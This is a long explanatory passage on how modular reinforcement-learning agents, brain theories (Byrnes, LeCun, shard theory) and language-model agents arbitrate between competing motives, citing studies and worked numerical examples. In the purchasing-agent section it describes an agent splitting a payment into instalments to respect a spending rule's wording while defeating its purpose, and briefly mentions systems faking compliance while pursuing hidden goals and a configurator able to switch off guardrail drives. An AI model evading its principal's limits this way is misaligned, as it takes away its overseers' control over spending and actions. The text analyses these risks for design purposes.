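Russell and Zimdars's result assumes that it makes sense to add the modules' rewards. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that if the rewards are not comparable, no acceptable arbitrator exists. They treated the modules as voters and applied a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved about collective choice. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list the five properties that an ideal arbitrator would have:

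- **Universality:** it can handle any set of modules.
- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers the same action, it selects that action.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** whether it favours A or B doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the scale of one module's values doesn't change its choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no module always gets its way.

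If there are at least three actions, no arbitrator has all five. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Multiplying all of a module's values by 10, or adding 50 to each of them, makes no difference to what the module would do on its own. If values have no common scale, the arbitrator should ignore such changes too.
2. When it compares two actions, it should look only at the modules' values for those two.
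3. Stretching and shifting can turn a module's values of 3 and 9 into 0 and 1, or into 50 and 1,000. The only thing that always survives is which of the two is higher.
4. The arbitrator can therefore use only the modules' rankings, which makes it a voting system. Arrow proved that no voting system has all the remaining properties.

Under majority voting, for example, every action can lose to another. If three modules rank three actions as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

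One way around this is to rescale each module's values so that its worst action gets 0 and its best gets 1. In the feeding example, the combined trip would still win, with a total of 1.29 against 1 for each of the others. But if a fourth action, shutting down, is added with a value of −30 for Feed and 3 for Recharge, Feed's other values all fall between 0.8 and 1 after rescaling. They then differ so little that the minder goes to the charger alone. Shutting down is neither module's best action, yet adding it changes the choice among the other three, so this arbitrator violates independence.

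### Who sets the exchange rates

A common currency avoids the impossibility by giving up scale invariance. If a unit has the same meaning in every module, multiplying one module's values by 10 indicates that its need matters more, and the arbitrator should respond. If Recharge's values in the feeding example were ten times as large, the minder would go only to the charger under either rule. The sum for that trip would be 92, against 77 for the combined trip, and Recharge would stand to lose 60, against 8 for Feed.

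The person or process that sets the sizes of the rewards therefore settles many of the conflicts in advance. In Humphrys's robot, a genetic algorithm, which is a search that imitates evolution, set them. It started with about 60 random combinations of reward sizes, tested each one in the house, and bred new combinations from the successful ones for about 30 generations. None of the modules received the house's overall score, but the search used that score to compare the combinations, so the single standard was applied in the robot's design rather than in its learning.

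The best reward for a module can depend on the rule for settling conflicts between modules, so it doesn't directly measure how much the module's goal matters. The best reward found for putting out a fire was 1.00 when the module with the highest Q won, but 0.34 under negotiated W-learning. It would be risky to infer from a module's reward how much an agent, or an animal, cares about the need that module serves.

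Simpkins and Isbell wanted programmers to be able to write modules independently and have them work together, without first agreeing on a common reward scale. They followed Bhat and colleagues' suggestion of a "benevolent dictator", a special module that chooses which of the others to follow. It has its own reward and learns from experience which module to follow in each situation, without using the modules' Q-values.

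Simpkins and Isbell tested their version, Arbi-Q, on a simulated rabbit in a five-by-five grid. One module looked for food and another avoided a wolf. An agent that used Sarsa and the sum rule did about as well as Arbi-Q at first, but when they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, its score fell and Arbi-Q's didn't. This is a real advantage, though the comparison favours Arbi-Q in that its chooser learned from the same points that the experimenters used to score the agents: 1 for eating, 0.5 for a step without food or wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf.

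Those points also determine how much a meal counts relative to a wolf, so the programmer still sets that balance, but in one place instead of across the modules. The chooser has a goal of its own, which makes it more than an arbitrator. It still does reasonably well on the test for inner controllers, because it only picks between modules that can already select actions and its learning rule is fully specified. It can also save less effort than the modules do, because if it needs the whole grid as input, it has to handle all 15,625 combinations of positions for rabbit, food and wolf, while each module handles 625.

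### Keeping four needs in balance

Animals have to keep several internal conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, near a set-point. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a single learner with a modular one on such a task. The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Its four internal levels started at 0.5, had a set-point of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step. Standing on one resource raised one level while the other three declined. The agent had to learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

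The single agent received one reward for reducing its overall distance from the set-points. The modular agent had four networks, each with a reward for its own level, and used the sum rule. All the networks received the same information, and each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Both agents used the discount factor that suited the single agent best.

The first experiment tested exploration. Learning agents usually start by acting at random to discover what is available, and their designers have to choose how long this lasts. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random actions from 100 to 1 per cent over periods ranging from one step to 10,000 steps. The single agent did better with longer periods. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single agents, even when the period lasted one step. This is probably because when one module takes the agent to food,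 the other three learn about a part of the grid that they would not have led it to.

In the second experiment, the researchers fixed one level at 20 halfway through and measured the other three. Averaged over 50 agents of each type, those three levels stayed steady in the modular agent but drifted in the single agent, with no clear recovery.

The second result may have less to do with modules than it seems, because the two agents had different reward formulas. A module's drive was in effect the square of its gap from the set-point. The single agent's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four gaps. Suppose one level is stuck 15 units from its set-point, and the agent reduces another gap from 2 to 1 while the last two are at zero:

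- The module responsible earns 2² − 1² = 3.
- The single agent earns √(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴), or about 0.03.

By this formula, the stuck level removed nearly all of the single agent's incentive to regulate the other levels. A single agent that added up the squares would still have received 3. It would be worth repeating the experiment with that agent before concluding that having one learner was the problem.

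Dulberg and colleagues extended the comparison to a variety of environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). The modular agents again explored without random actions and coped better with changing environments. They also kept their needs in balance as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes the last two advantages to the built-in exploration and to more efficient representation of the task, and suggests that this may be why people have so often described themselves as having multiple selves. The simulations show that such a design can be useful, but they are not evidence that the human mind has it.

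The 2022 paper gives doubts about whether the brain has a common currency as one reason to consider modules. Yet the sum rule needs one, since it adds a unit of value for water to a unit of value for food. Exchange rates hardly mattered in that experiment because all four needs had the same starting level, set-point and rate of decline. They would matter a great deal in an animal that can survive for weeks without food but only days without water. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a further learner could adjust the weight of each drive as circumstances change. That learner would need a standard of its own, as Arbi-Q's chooser does.

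### When one learner does better

With enough experience, a single Q-learner that stores every action value separately converges on the best possible policy for its reward, so no modular agent can do better by that measure. Modules help when the problem is too large to learn completely or the agent has too little time, as is normal for animals and robots.

Separate modules also can't easily share what they learn. *CURIOUS* (2018) trained a simulated robot arm on several types of goal and found that one network for all of them outperformed a separate expert for each. The paper suggests that what the network learned for one type of goal helped it with similar ones, but the shared network was also more prone to forgetting. The robot arm worked on one type of goal at a time, so this result is about sharing skills more than settling conflicts. It would apply to the minder if feeding and rescuing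 both required learning to pick up a baby.

Some needs also depend on one another. A meal is worth nothing to a baby that is still in the ditch, so the value of being both fed and safe is not the sum of the two separate values. A single reward can represent this dependence directly, but modules with separate rewards can't unless someone changes what each module measures.

There may be little reason to divide an agent that has only a few needs. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) uses one agent for a two-resource problem because it aims to imitate a whole autonomous animal. It doesn't compare that agent with a modular one, so its results don't show at what point a second learner would have helped. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes Dulberg and colleagues' modular design as more efficient in complex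 environments.

Other researchers divide an agent for reasons unrelated to competing needs. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) deals with agents whose tasks change over time and that must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. It puts an arbitration mechanism over a set of learners that learn in different ways. An ensemble can keep an old solution in one member while another adapts. Engineers therefore have a reason to use several learners even in an agent with one goal, so finding several learners in a system would not show that it has several motives.

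In most of these agents, experience changes the Q-values but never the rewards, so a module rewarded for picking up dirt will be rewarded for it as long as the module exists. Humphrys imagined a more radical change, in which whole modules come into existence, compete and die out like species in a rainforest. Under negotiated W-learning, the existing modules would have nothing to relearn when a new one arrived, although the balance of power between them would change at once. He also pictured an elderly mind in which the weights of the established modules all rise to keep a new one out. Something would still have to create the new module and give it a reward, and in his experiments the programmer and the genetic search did this.

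## Separating the evaluator from the planner: Byrnes, LeCun and shard theory

Humphrys's house robot received a reward for picking up dirt, but it chose its next move using the values it had learned to expect. A learning agent therefore has two kinds of evaluation, the signal that trains it and the learned estimates it acts on. Three proposals from AI research relate them differently. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of human-level AI, thinks largely innate parts of the brain train a learned score for every thought. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, designed an agent whose planner uses a fixed evaluator directly. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argue that reward creates many separate influences on an agent's choices, which need not aim at reward. Changing an agent's aims would mean altering a different part in each case.

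### Thoughts and their valence

Byrnes divides the brain into a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, and a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex. The steering subsystem contains innate drives, such as the drives to eat when hungry, avoid pain and feel liked. The learning subsystem produces thoughts and uses signals from those drives to learn how motivating each thought is, which Byrnes calls the thought's valence. A drive can also change a thought's valence immediately. For example, an empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which neurons in the hypothalamus detect, and the thought of food becomes more appealing.

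In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last essay in a series that began in 2024, Byrnes describes how thoughts lead to action. A thought with positive valence stays in mind and starts a search for ways to make it come true, while a thought with negative valence drops out. Plans are thoughts too, so they go through the same process. For example, someone might like the idea of driving to the beach, but it reminds them of the traffic, which they dislike, so they stay at home.

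Keeping the positive thoughts and dropping the negative ones is almost as simple as what the nursery comparator does. Most of the difficulty lies in coming up with good plans and scoring them, and Byrnes attributes both to "complex learned heuristics". He explains in general terms where these heuristics come from, but not in enough detail to build them.

### Getting out of bed

Byrnes applies the theory to akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement. In his example, a man has a train to catch, but his pillow is soft. The thought "myself getting up and catching the train" has positive valence, and Byrnes calls it self-reflective because the man appears in it. The thought of the soft pillow also has positive valence, but it is only about the pillow.

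Each thought starts its own search for a plan. The thought of the train might lead the man to promise himself a coffee at the station and to move one foot at a time. The thought of the pillow might lead him to stay put and look for reasons why five more minutes would be fine. His mind can switch between the two.

The train has an advantage, however. Elaborate plans often involve managing one's own mind, and making such a plan brings up the thought of oneself pursuing the goal. If that thought is unpleasant, the plan loses its appeal. Someone trying to give up smoking could plan to visit a friend whose house smells of smoke, so that the smell would overcome his resolution. But he would have to think of himself as deliberately breaking a commitment, which would probably put him off. He might still take a cigarette from a bag on impulse, because such a quick plan need not bring up thoughts of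 himself.

Byrnes has since suggested one reason self-reflective thoughts appeal to people. If a student's friends and idols admire studious people, the thought of himself studying reminds him of their approval.

This account gives Frankfurt's second-order volitions a practical role. Someone can use more strategies to pursue a desire he is happy to see in himself than one he would rather not have, although other desires may still override it. The advantage is only practical, so it doesn't answer Watson's question about why the desire should have any special authority.

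Byrnes explains willpower as one of these strategies. The man concentrates on the thought of getting up so firmly that he doesn't notice the pillow. Byrnes suggests that this sometimes fails because people have an innate drive to avoid deliberately controlling their attention. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the thought of getting up has a valence of 5, and shutting out the pillow takes four units of attention. If each unit lowers the plan's valence by 1, the total is still 1, and the man gets up. If he is tired and each unit lowers it by 1.5, the total is −1, and he drops the plan. Using only three units would leave the total at 0.5, but he would notice the pillow again, so willpower alone can't get him out of bed that morning.

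The proposed drive has a plausible purpose, since stray thoughts are sometimes useful and concentrating hard blocks them. But Byrnes knows of no experiment that has looked for the corresponding signal in the brain, and he designed the hypothesis partly to fit the everyday experience it explains.

### The Active Self

The man would probably say, "I was fighting the urge to stay in bed." Byrnes calls the "I" in such descriptions the Active Self. He argues that it is part of the brain's model of itself, not the source of anyone's motives.

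In Byrnes's view, the brain learns to predict its own activity much as it learns to predict other people. It can't foresee each thought, but it can often foresee where a series of thoughts will lead, and it represents this pattern as someone who wants the result. When the man thinks with pleasure of himself getting up, he attributes the wish to the Active Self. The pull of the pillow doesn't involve thinking about himself, so it seems to come from outside. Byrnes thinks both the wish and the pull arise from thoughts with positive valence.

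The model also represents the Active Self's wants as having no earlier cause. Byrnes thinks this is why people can feel insulted to learn that neurons in the hypothalamus contribute to their desire for justice, just as other neurons there contribute to their desire for food. Minsky also regarded the single Self as one of the mind's models, but Byrnes explains in more detail how the model could form.

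Byrnes argues that people's motives don't become very different when their sense of the Active Self changes greatly, which suggests that the Active Self isn't the source of those motives. Some experienced meditators report that they no longer feel able to make decisions, yet they write books and pursue tenure. People under hypnosis are motivated to obey, but he thinks this is close to the ordinary wish to follow someone they admire and trust.

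These cases are good evidence that people can be motivated without feeling that they are in charge. They don't show that the brain has no executive, because an executive like Buehler's could allocate attention without the person being aware of it.

Until January 2026, Byrnes called the Active Self "the homunculus". He renamed it because he came to think that people's ideas of themselves vary more than he had realised, and that "homunculus" had connotations some people would not recognise. The new name also avoids confusion with the homunculus objection, which doesn't apply here because Byrnes is only explaining why people believe they have an inner agent.

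### LeCun's cost module

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun, then at Meta, proposed an agent with a separate module for evaluation. By 2026 he was executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

The agent's cost module calculates a single number for its discomfort, which LeCun calls energy. The agent tries to keep this number low over time. For a state s of the world, the cost is a weighted sum:

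C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, a set of fixed drives such as pain or hunger. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans* also mentions discomfort from breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour. The TC terms make up the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The weights are u and v.

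The critic learns from a memory of past states and the discomfort that followed them. Suppose the robot minder leaves the nursery with a 30 per cent charge, and ten minutes later its battery is nearly flat. The critic learns to predict later discomfort when the minder leaves the nursery at that charge.

When the agent plans, it goes through a loop:

1. The actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
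2. The world model predicts the states that would result.
3. The cost module adds up the discomfort of those states.
4. The actor changes the plan to reduce the total, and the agent repeats steps 2 to 4 until the cost is low.
5. The agent carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

Planning this way is slow, so the agent can also train a policy module to imitate its best plans. The policy module then reacts to a situation without using the world model or the cost module.

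### Whether the configurator is a homunculus

A module called the configurator prepares the other modules for each task. It can direct perception towards relevant objects, adapt the world model and change the weights in the cost module. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the configurator's influence. The minder's planner chooses the option with the lower total.

| Plan | Baby's distress | Low battery | Total with equal weights | Total with battery weight doubled |
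|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed first | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Recharge first | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The minder feeds the baby first if the weights are equal, but recharges first if the configurator doubles the weight given to the battery. The configurator can settle the conflict without adding a motive or choosing an action.

LeCun calls the configurator "the main controller of the agent", and it meets much of the definition of a top-level controller. It does less than the whole agent, since other modules predict, evaluate and plan. But LeCun also describes the configurator as the most mysterious module in the design. He says setting subgoals may be its most important function, but leaves open how it could learn to divide a complex task into subgoals. He explains how its commands could take effect, for example through changed weights or extra inputs to a neural network, but not how it would decide which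 commands to give. It therefore fails the second part of the test for inner controllers, as Baddeley's central executive did.

LeCun includes the configurator so that the agent can use one world model for many tasks. The agent can then apply what it learns in one task to another, and it needs less memory, but it can plan only one complex task at a time. He speculates that a brain large enough for many separate world models wouldn't need a configurator. He also suggests that the illusion of consciousness may be a side effect of such a module. His account therefore ties something like a sense of self to a real controller, whereas Byrnes doesn't think any controller corresponds to the Active Self.

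The configurator also complicates LeCun's attempt to keep the agent's basic drives fixed. He says the intrinsic cost must not change through learning or outside interference, because the agent's behaviour could then drift. But the configurator could effectively turn off a drive by setting its weight to zero. LeCun recognises the risk to safety guardrails and prefers to make the critic the more flexible part. This reduces the risk, but a learned subgoal with a large enough weight could still outweigh a guardrail.

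### How a fixed evaluator could recognise joy

LeCun suggests that an engineer could motivate empathy by lowering the agent's discomfort when it perceives joy in people nearby. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes accepts that the design might lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard problem centred on the intrinsic cost.

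The example of joy shows why this is difficult. The intrinsic cost is fixed, but it depends on a learned description of the world. If perception keeps learning, a signal that represented a smiling face last month may represent something else today. An engineer could connect the intrinsic cost directly to the camera, but then a photograph of a smile might lower the cost as well.

Byrnes's theory of the brain has a similar difficulty. If people have an innate drive to feel liked, their genes must somehow connect fixed circuits in the steering subsystem to a learned understanding of what other people think of them. He considers this a very tricky problem and has made human social instincts his main research topic.

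Turner and Pope argue that genes can't specify where a brain will store a concept such as death, just as an engineer can't know in advance where a neural network will store the concept of a tree. They conclude instead that evolution must have relied mostly on simple rewards, and that people learn their more complex values.

One objection to Turner and Pope's view is that political attitudes are partly heritable. Mathematical ability apparently is too, and few people would infer that genes contain mathematics. Genes could influence either one through how a brain learns, so heritability is compatible with Turner and Pope's view, but this doesn't establish that no complex value is innate.

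### Values as shards

Their alternative is shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates it with friendship. Seeing a friend smile activates a person's reward system. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such experiences, the person has a friendship "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations.

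Several shards can be active at once, and Turner and Pope compare their influence to bidding. If a child has learned to like juice, a juice shard favours plans that the child expects to lead to juice, while other shards may favour different plans. Evaluation is therefore spread across the learned system. The bidding resembles Redgrave and colleagues' account of the basal ganglia, but they described a selector in much more detail than shard theory does.

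*Shard Theory: An Overview* describes the theory as a research programme about how reinforcement schedules shape the values of learning agents in general, not only people. In "Reward is not the optimization target", an essay in the series *Shard Theory* by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever led to it, but the agent need not represent reward or want it. The child wants juice, even if the wanting began with a reward in the child's brain. An agent could still come to want reward itself if training strengthened thoughts about the reward signal.

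LeCun's agent is different because it is designed with the goal of minimising intrinsic cost, which its planner calculates for imagined states. This doesn't refute Turner's claim, which fits best where reward arrives after an action and only adjusts the learner. The two proposals conflict more directly over people, since LeCun compares his intrinsic cost to structures in the brain.

Another objection is that human values are less tied to particular situations than shard theory implies. In *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?*, ErisApprentice (2024) argues that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but neglects top-down influences. For example, someone persuaded that eating meat is wrong may at once stop eating it at home, in restaurants and at weddings. A shard theorist could reply that shards respond to a person's concepts as well as their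 surroundings, so one belief could affect all these situations. This is reasonable, but if a shard can respond to any concept, the theory needs a more specific account of when a shard will become active.

### What happens when one part changes

The proposals make different predictions about altering an agent. Suppose engineers build three robot minders, one based on each theory, and all three learn to seek a charger when their batteries run low. Someone then disconnects the signal that makes a low battery bad.

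If the signal were disconnected in the minder based on Byrnes's theory, the thought of the charger would immediately lose the part of its appeal that came directly from the signal, and the learned part would fade with experience. LeCun's minder would stop counting a low battery as an intrinsic cost in its next plan, but its critic would keep predicting discomfort until it had retrained. A policy module might also keep sending the minder to the charger out of habit. The shard-theory minder would not change at first, because reward had only trained the influences on its choices. It would keep going to the charger in familiar situations until further learning weakened the habit.

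An engineer could also alter what an agent has learned. Byrnes imagines finding the structure that an AI uses to represent Alice helping Bob, replacing Alice with the AI and Bob with its supervisor, and giving the result positive valence. This single edit might make the AI want to help its supervisor, although he warns that a lot could still go wrong. But altering only a person's idea of the Active Self should affect their motives much less, mainly by changing which thoughts bring others to mind.

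Shard theory predicts that weakening one shard would mainly affect choices in the situations that activate it. No single edit would replace all the agent's aims unless one shard dominated the rest.

### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied a neural network that fits some of shard theory's ideas. The network has about 3.5 million parameters and controls a mouse in a maze containing cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner.

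The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse reached a square where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They tried to predict its choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and both the straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting the cheese, so using the distances eliminated about 38 per cent of the errors.

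The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. This suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggered the pursuit, since a planner that considered only route length would ignore how close the cheese was through a wall. The researchers found mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese locations.

These results support the idea of influences that depend on context, but a single rule such as "go to the top right unless cheese is close" could produce much the same behaviour without two separate goals. Mini and colleagues therefore also looked inside the network. About halfway through it, 11 of 128 channels (groups of activations) appeared to track the location of the cheese.

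To test this, they replaced the activity of these channels with activity recorded in other mazes. The replacement changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through information about where the cheese is, but they seem to carry some other information too.

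The researchers could also steer the mouse without retraining the network. Increasing just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage often sent it towards the corresponding part of the maze, although it ignored some targets. To measure their control, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this figure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step of a ten-step path had those probabilities, the mouse would follow the whole path about 1.3 per cent of the time with one channel edited and 2.6 per cent with all 11. These percentages exclude cases where the mouse leaves the path and reaches the target later.

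Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Shard theory predicts this kind of distributed control. But the mouse behaved as if the cheese had moved, so the edits may have changed the network's information about where the cheese was without changing its tendency to pursue cheese.

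## Agents built on language models

Nobody had written down the mouse's goal, so Mini and colleagues had to look inside a network to find out what it was pursuing. When an agent is built on a language model, much of what it is supposed to do is written in ordinary sentences. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer trains it first on a huge amount of writing and then to act as a helpful assistant. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a search engine, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

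Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, point out that most conversational agents have no explicit motivational architecture, and that any motivation they have is implicit in their prompts or training. Reading a prompt doesn't reveal how much weight the model will give each sentence in it.

### One errand, six sources of motives

Suppose the manager of the nursery uses an online purchasing agent to order a new battery for the robot minder, and wants it by Friday. The agent could get motives from six places:

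| Source | What it contributes | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Tendencies to help, to finish tasks and to refuse some requests | The developer, by further training |
| Developer's or operator's instructions | "Ask before spending more than £300" | The developer, or the company that runs the service |
| User | "Get a battery by Friday" | The manager |
| Coordinating model | "Find compatible batteries", sent to a second model | The coordinating model |
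| Stored notes | "The last supplier delivered late" | Any person or model able to edit the notes |
| Other agents | A seller's agent suggests buying two today | Whoever runs the seller's agent |

The weights (the numbers that training adjusts) play a part in every row, because the text has no influence until the network processes it. For example, the note about the last supplier triggers a motive if the weights make the model inclined to avoid late deliveries, but the note is not itself a motive.

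The errand might go as follows:

1. The coordinating model receives the request and sends the search to the second model.
2. The second model finds a battery for £280 that would arrive on Monday and one for £340 that would arrive on Thursday.
3. The deadline now conflicts with the spending rule. The coordinating model could ask the manager to approve £340, or buy the cheaper battery and miss the deadline. It could also pay for the dearer one in two instalments of £170, which respects the wording of the rule and defeats its purpose.
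4. The coordinating model writes a request for one of these actions, and the program carries it out.

Motives arise at several points, including step 3, where the agent forms the aim of splitting the payment, which nobody gave it. The model evaluates motives mostly inside the network, although it may write out some of its reasoning. The conflict ends when the model writes its request, unless something outside the model blocks the request. If the payment system rejects any order above £300, that limit has final authority over single payments, like a ditch brake that no command can release. If the limit is only a sentence in the instructions, it is one influence among several. The last column of the table covers revision. The notes are unusual because a model that can edit them can change what it will pursue next week without any change to its weights.

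The coordinating model, which resembles a top-level controller, may be a copy of the model it directs. If so, it does as much as the whole agent, and dividing the task between the two copies doesn't explain how either decides whether a deadline matters more than a spending limit.

### A mission in the top layer

In *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities*, Shapiro, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed an explicit structure for agents built on language models. Their ACE framework is a stack of six layers in which control flows down and information flows up. The top layer, called the Aspirational Layer, holds a written constitution with three general imperatives: reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding. The constitution can also include a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a mission for the particular agent. The layers below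 set a strategy, keep a model of the agent's own abilities, make a plan, choose the next task and carry it out.

One example is Jeeves, a household robot whose mission is to serve its owners obediently. The mission ranks below the three imperatives, so Jeeves would politely refuse an order that conflicted with them. Some of Jeeves's motives originate below the top layer, the Aspirational Layer. The strategy layer detects clutter and the family's annoyance, which leads to the goal of tidying up, and the layer that models the robot detects a low battery, which leads to the goal of recharging. In the fifth layer, a "frustration" function compares successes with failures and can prompt a switch to another task. The Aspirational Layer supplies the standards that these goals must meet and has the authority to change any layer below it.

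Shapiro and colleagues designed ACE to prevent lower processes from taking over, as a fight-or-flight response can in a person. They describe it as a mind without Freud's id, the part that contains the instincts. Sloman's H-CogAff does the opposite and lets alarms interrupt everything else. ACE's fifth layer can switch to a more urgent task, but it should report moral dilemmas to the top layer. A robot that sees a child reaching for a hot pan may not have time to do that.

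People can read the constitution, and many models can share it. But its three imperatives have no order of priority, so it doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. A painful diagnosis, for example, increases a patient's understanding but may also increase their suffering. Shapiro and colleagues leave such judgments to language models, preferably several at once. An engineer could already build this layer by giving a model the constitution and asking for a verdict, but that wouldn't specify how the model reaches the verdict. The layer therefore does little better on the test for inner controllers than a component that "works out what matters most".

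### Motives as numbers that anyone can inspect

Mikeda and Goertzel start from needs instead of a mission. Their design descends from MicroPsi, which has needs and urges, but they adapt the needs to conversation. These include competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, legitimacy and caring for the user. The agent tries to keep each need within a target range, so it shouldn't keep comforting someone indefinitely. The design stores the level of each need as a number outside the language model, where an engineer can read it.

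The design has ten stages, and its main idea is to separate three operations that a language model would otherwise perform together. Modulation sets the agent's style of thinking from its current needs, such as how fast or thoroughly it thinks. Appraisal then interprets the situation in that style. Finally, decision chooses an abstract action, such as "clarify" or "stay silent", before the agent writes any words.

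In one worked example, a student arrives in distress at a session with an agent that teaches meditation:

1. The needs for care, closeness and competence rise sharply.
2. Modulation makes the agent quick to respond, warm and attentive to the student. A label for this combined state reads "concern".
3. Appraisal classifies the situation as distress, together with an emotional opening.
4. The agent generates several possible actions. A fast process favours expressing empathy, and a slower one favours expressing empathy and then guiding the student's breathing. The second option wins.
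5. The student's reply shows whether the needs have changed as expected. If they have, the agent becomes more likely to choose the same action in similar situations.

The fast process has a weight, λ, that rises with urgency and falls when the situation calls for careful thought. In the battery errand, suppose the fast process scores "order now" at 0.8 and "ask the manager" at 0.2, and the slow process gives the reverse (these numbers are invented). If λ is 0.3, asking wins by 0.62 to 0.38. If the deadline is an hour away and λ rises to 0.7, ordering wins by the same margin, even though the scores from each process are unchanged.

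The slow process scores each action by adding up its contribution to every goal:

score = sum over goals of (weight × support × (1 − objection))

Support is the geometric mean of the considerations in the action's favour, which stops one strong consideration from hiding a weak one. Two considerations of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. The formula then multiplies by (1 − objection) for each objection. Mikeda and Goertzel say this gives strong objections something like a veto, especially objections about legitimacy or safety.

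As written, the veto is weaker than that, because an objection cancels only the contribution of the goal it is attached to. Suppose competence has a weight of 3 and legitimacy a weight of 1. Splitting the payment gets support of 0.9 under each goal but a total objection under legitimacy. Asking the manager gets support of 0.5 under competence, because she may not reply in time, and 0.9 under legitimacy, with no objections.

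- Splitting the payment: 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 2.7
- Asking the manager: 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.4

The agent splits the payment despite the strongest possible objection. A designer could fix this by attaching the objection to every goal, so that splitting would score zero. Because the formula is explicit, anyone can find and correct the fault, which is harder with a constitution that a language model interprets.

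Part of the design still depends on processes that nobody can inspect in this way. A language model helps generate possible actions, so an aim such as splitting the payment could enter at this stage without appearing among the needs. Mikeda and Goertzel admit that they say more about what this stage should produce than about how it should produce it. They also acknowledge that a system could learn to fake compliance while pursuing a hidden objective, and recommend keeping auditable records of its states and actions.

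Neither design existed as a complete system when its inventors described it. Shapiro and colleagues say that each layer of ACE builds on existing research and industry practice, but that the full model had not been implemented. Mikeda and Goertzel worked out some of the mathematics of their architecture, but their example, a meditation teacher, exists only on paper. Subasioglu and Subasioglu also propose separating an agent's core directives from the layer that coordinates its work, and their system is unbuilt too. There is therefore no evidence yet that any of these structures controls an agent better than a well-written prompt.

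### Whether a model has preferences of its own

The weights may contain preferences that no designer listed. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, many times over. They then fitted a model in which every outcome has an average utility and some random variation:

probability of choosing A over B = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

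Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If A's average is one unit higher than B's and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose A about 84 per cent of the time. If a language model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the formula would fit its choices badly, since no set of averages could produce that pattern.

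Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more consistent choices, which a utility function fitted better. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. These systems included some values that no developer would have chosen, such as valuing human lives differently depending on the country.

Critics reply that the preferences shift with the wording. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the related practice of inferring a model's cultural values from its survey answers, and found that the answers varied greatly with the format. Forced choices can also create an appearance of preference. If experimenters present each pair in both orders, a model that always picks the first option will choose each option half the time. The fitted utilities will then indicate indifference, although the model is only choosing by position.

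Both findings could be right, since answers can be consistent within one format and change when the format does. For an agent, it matters more whether the preferences affect what it does when nobody asks about them. A model might rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire and still order the battery the same way whatever its ranking.

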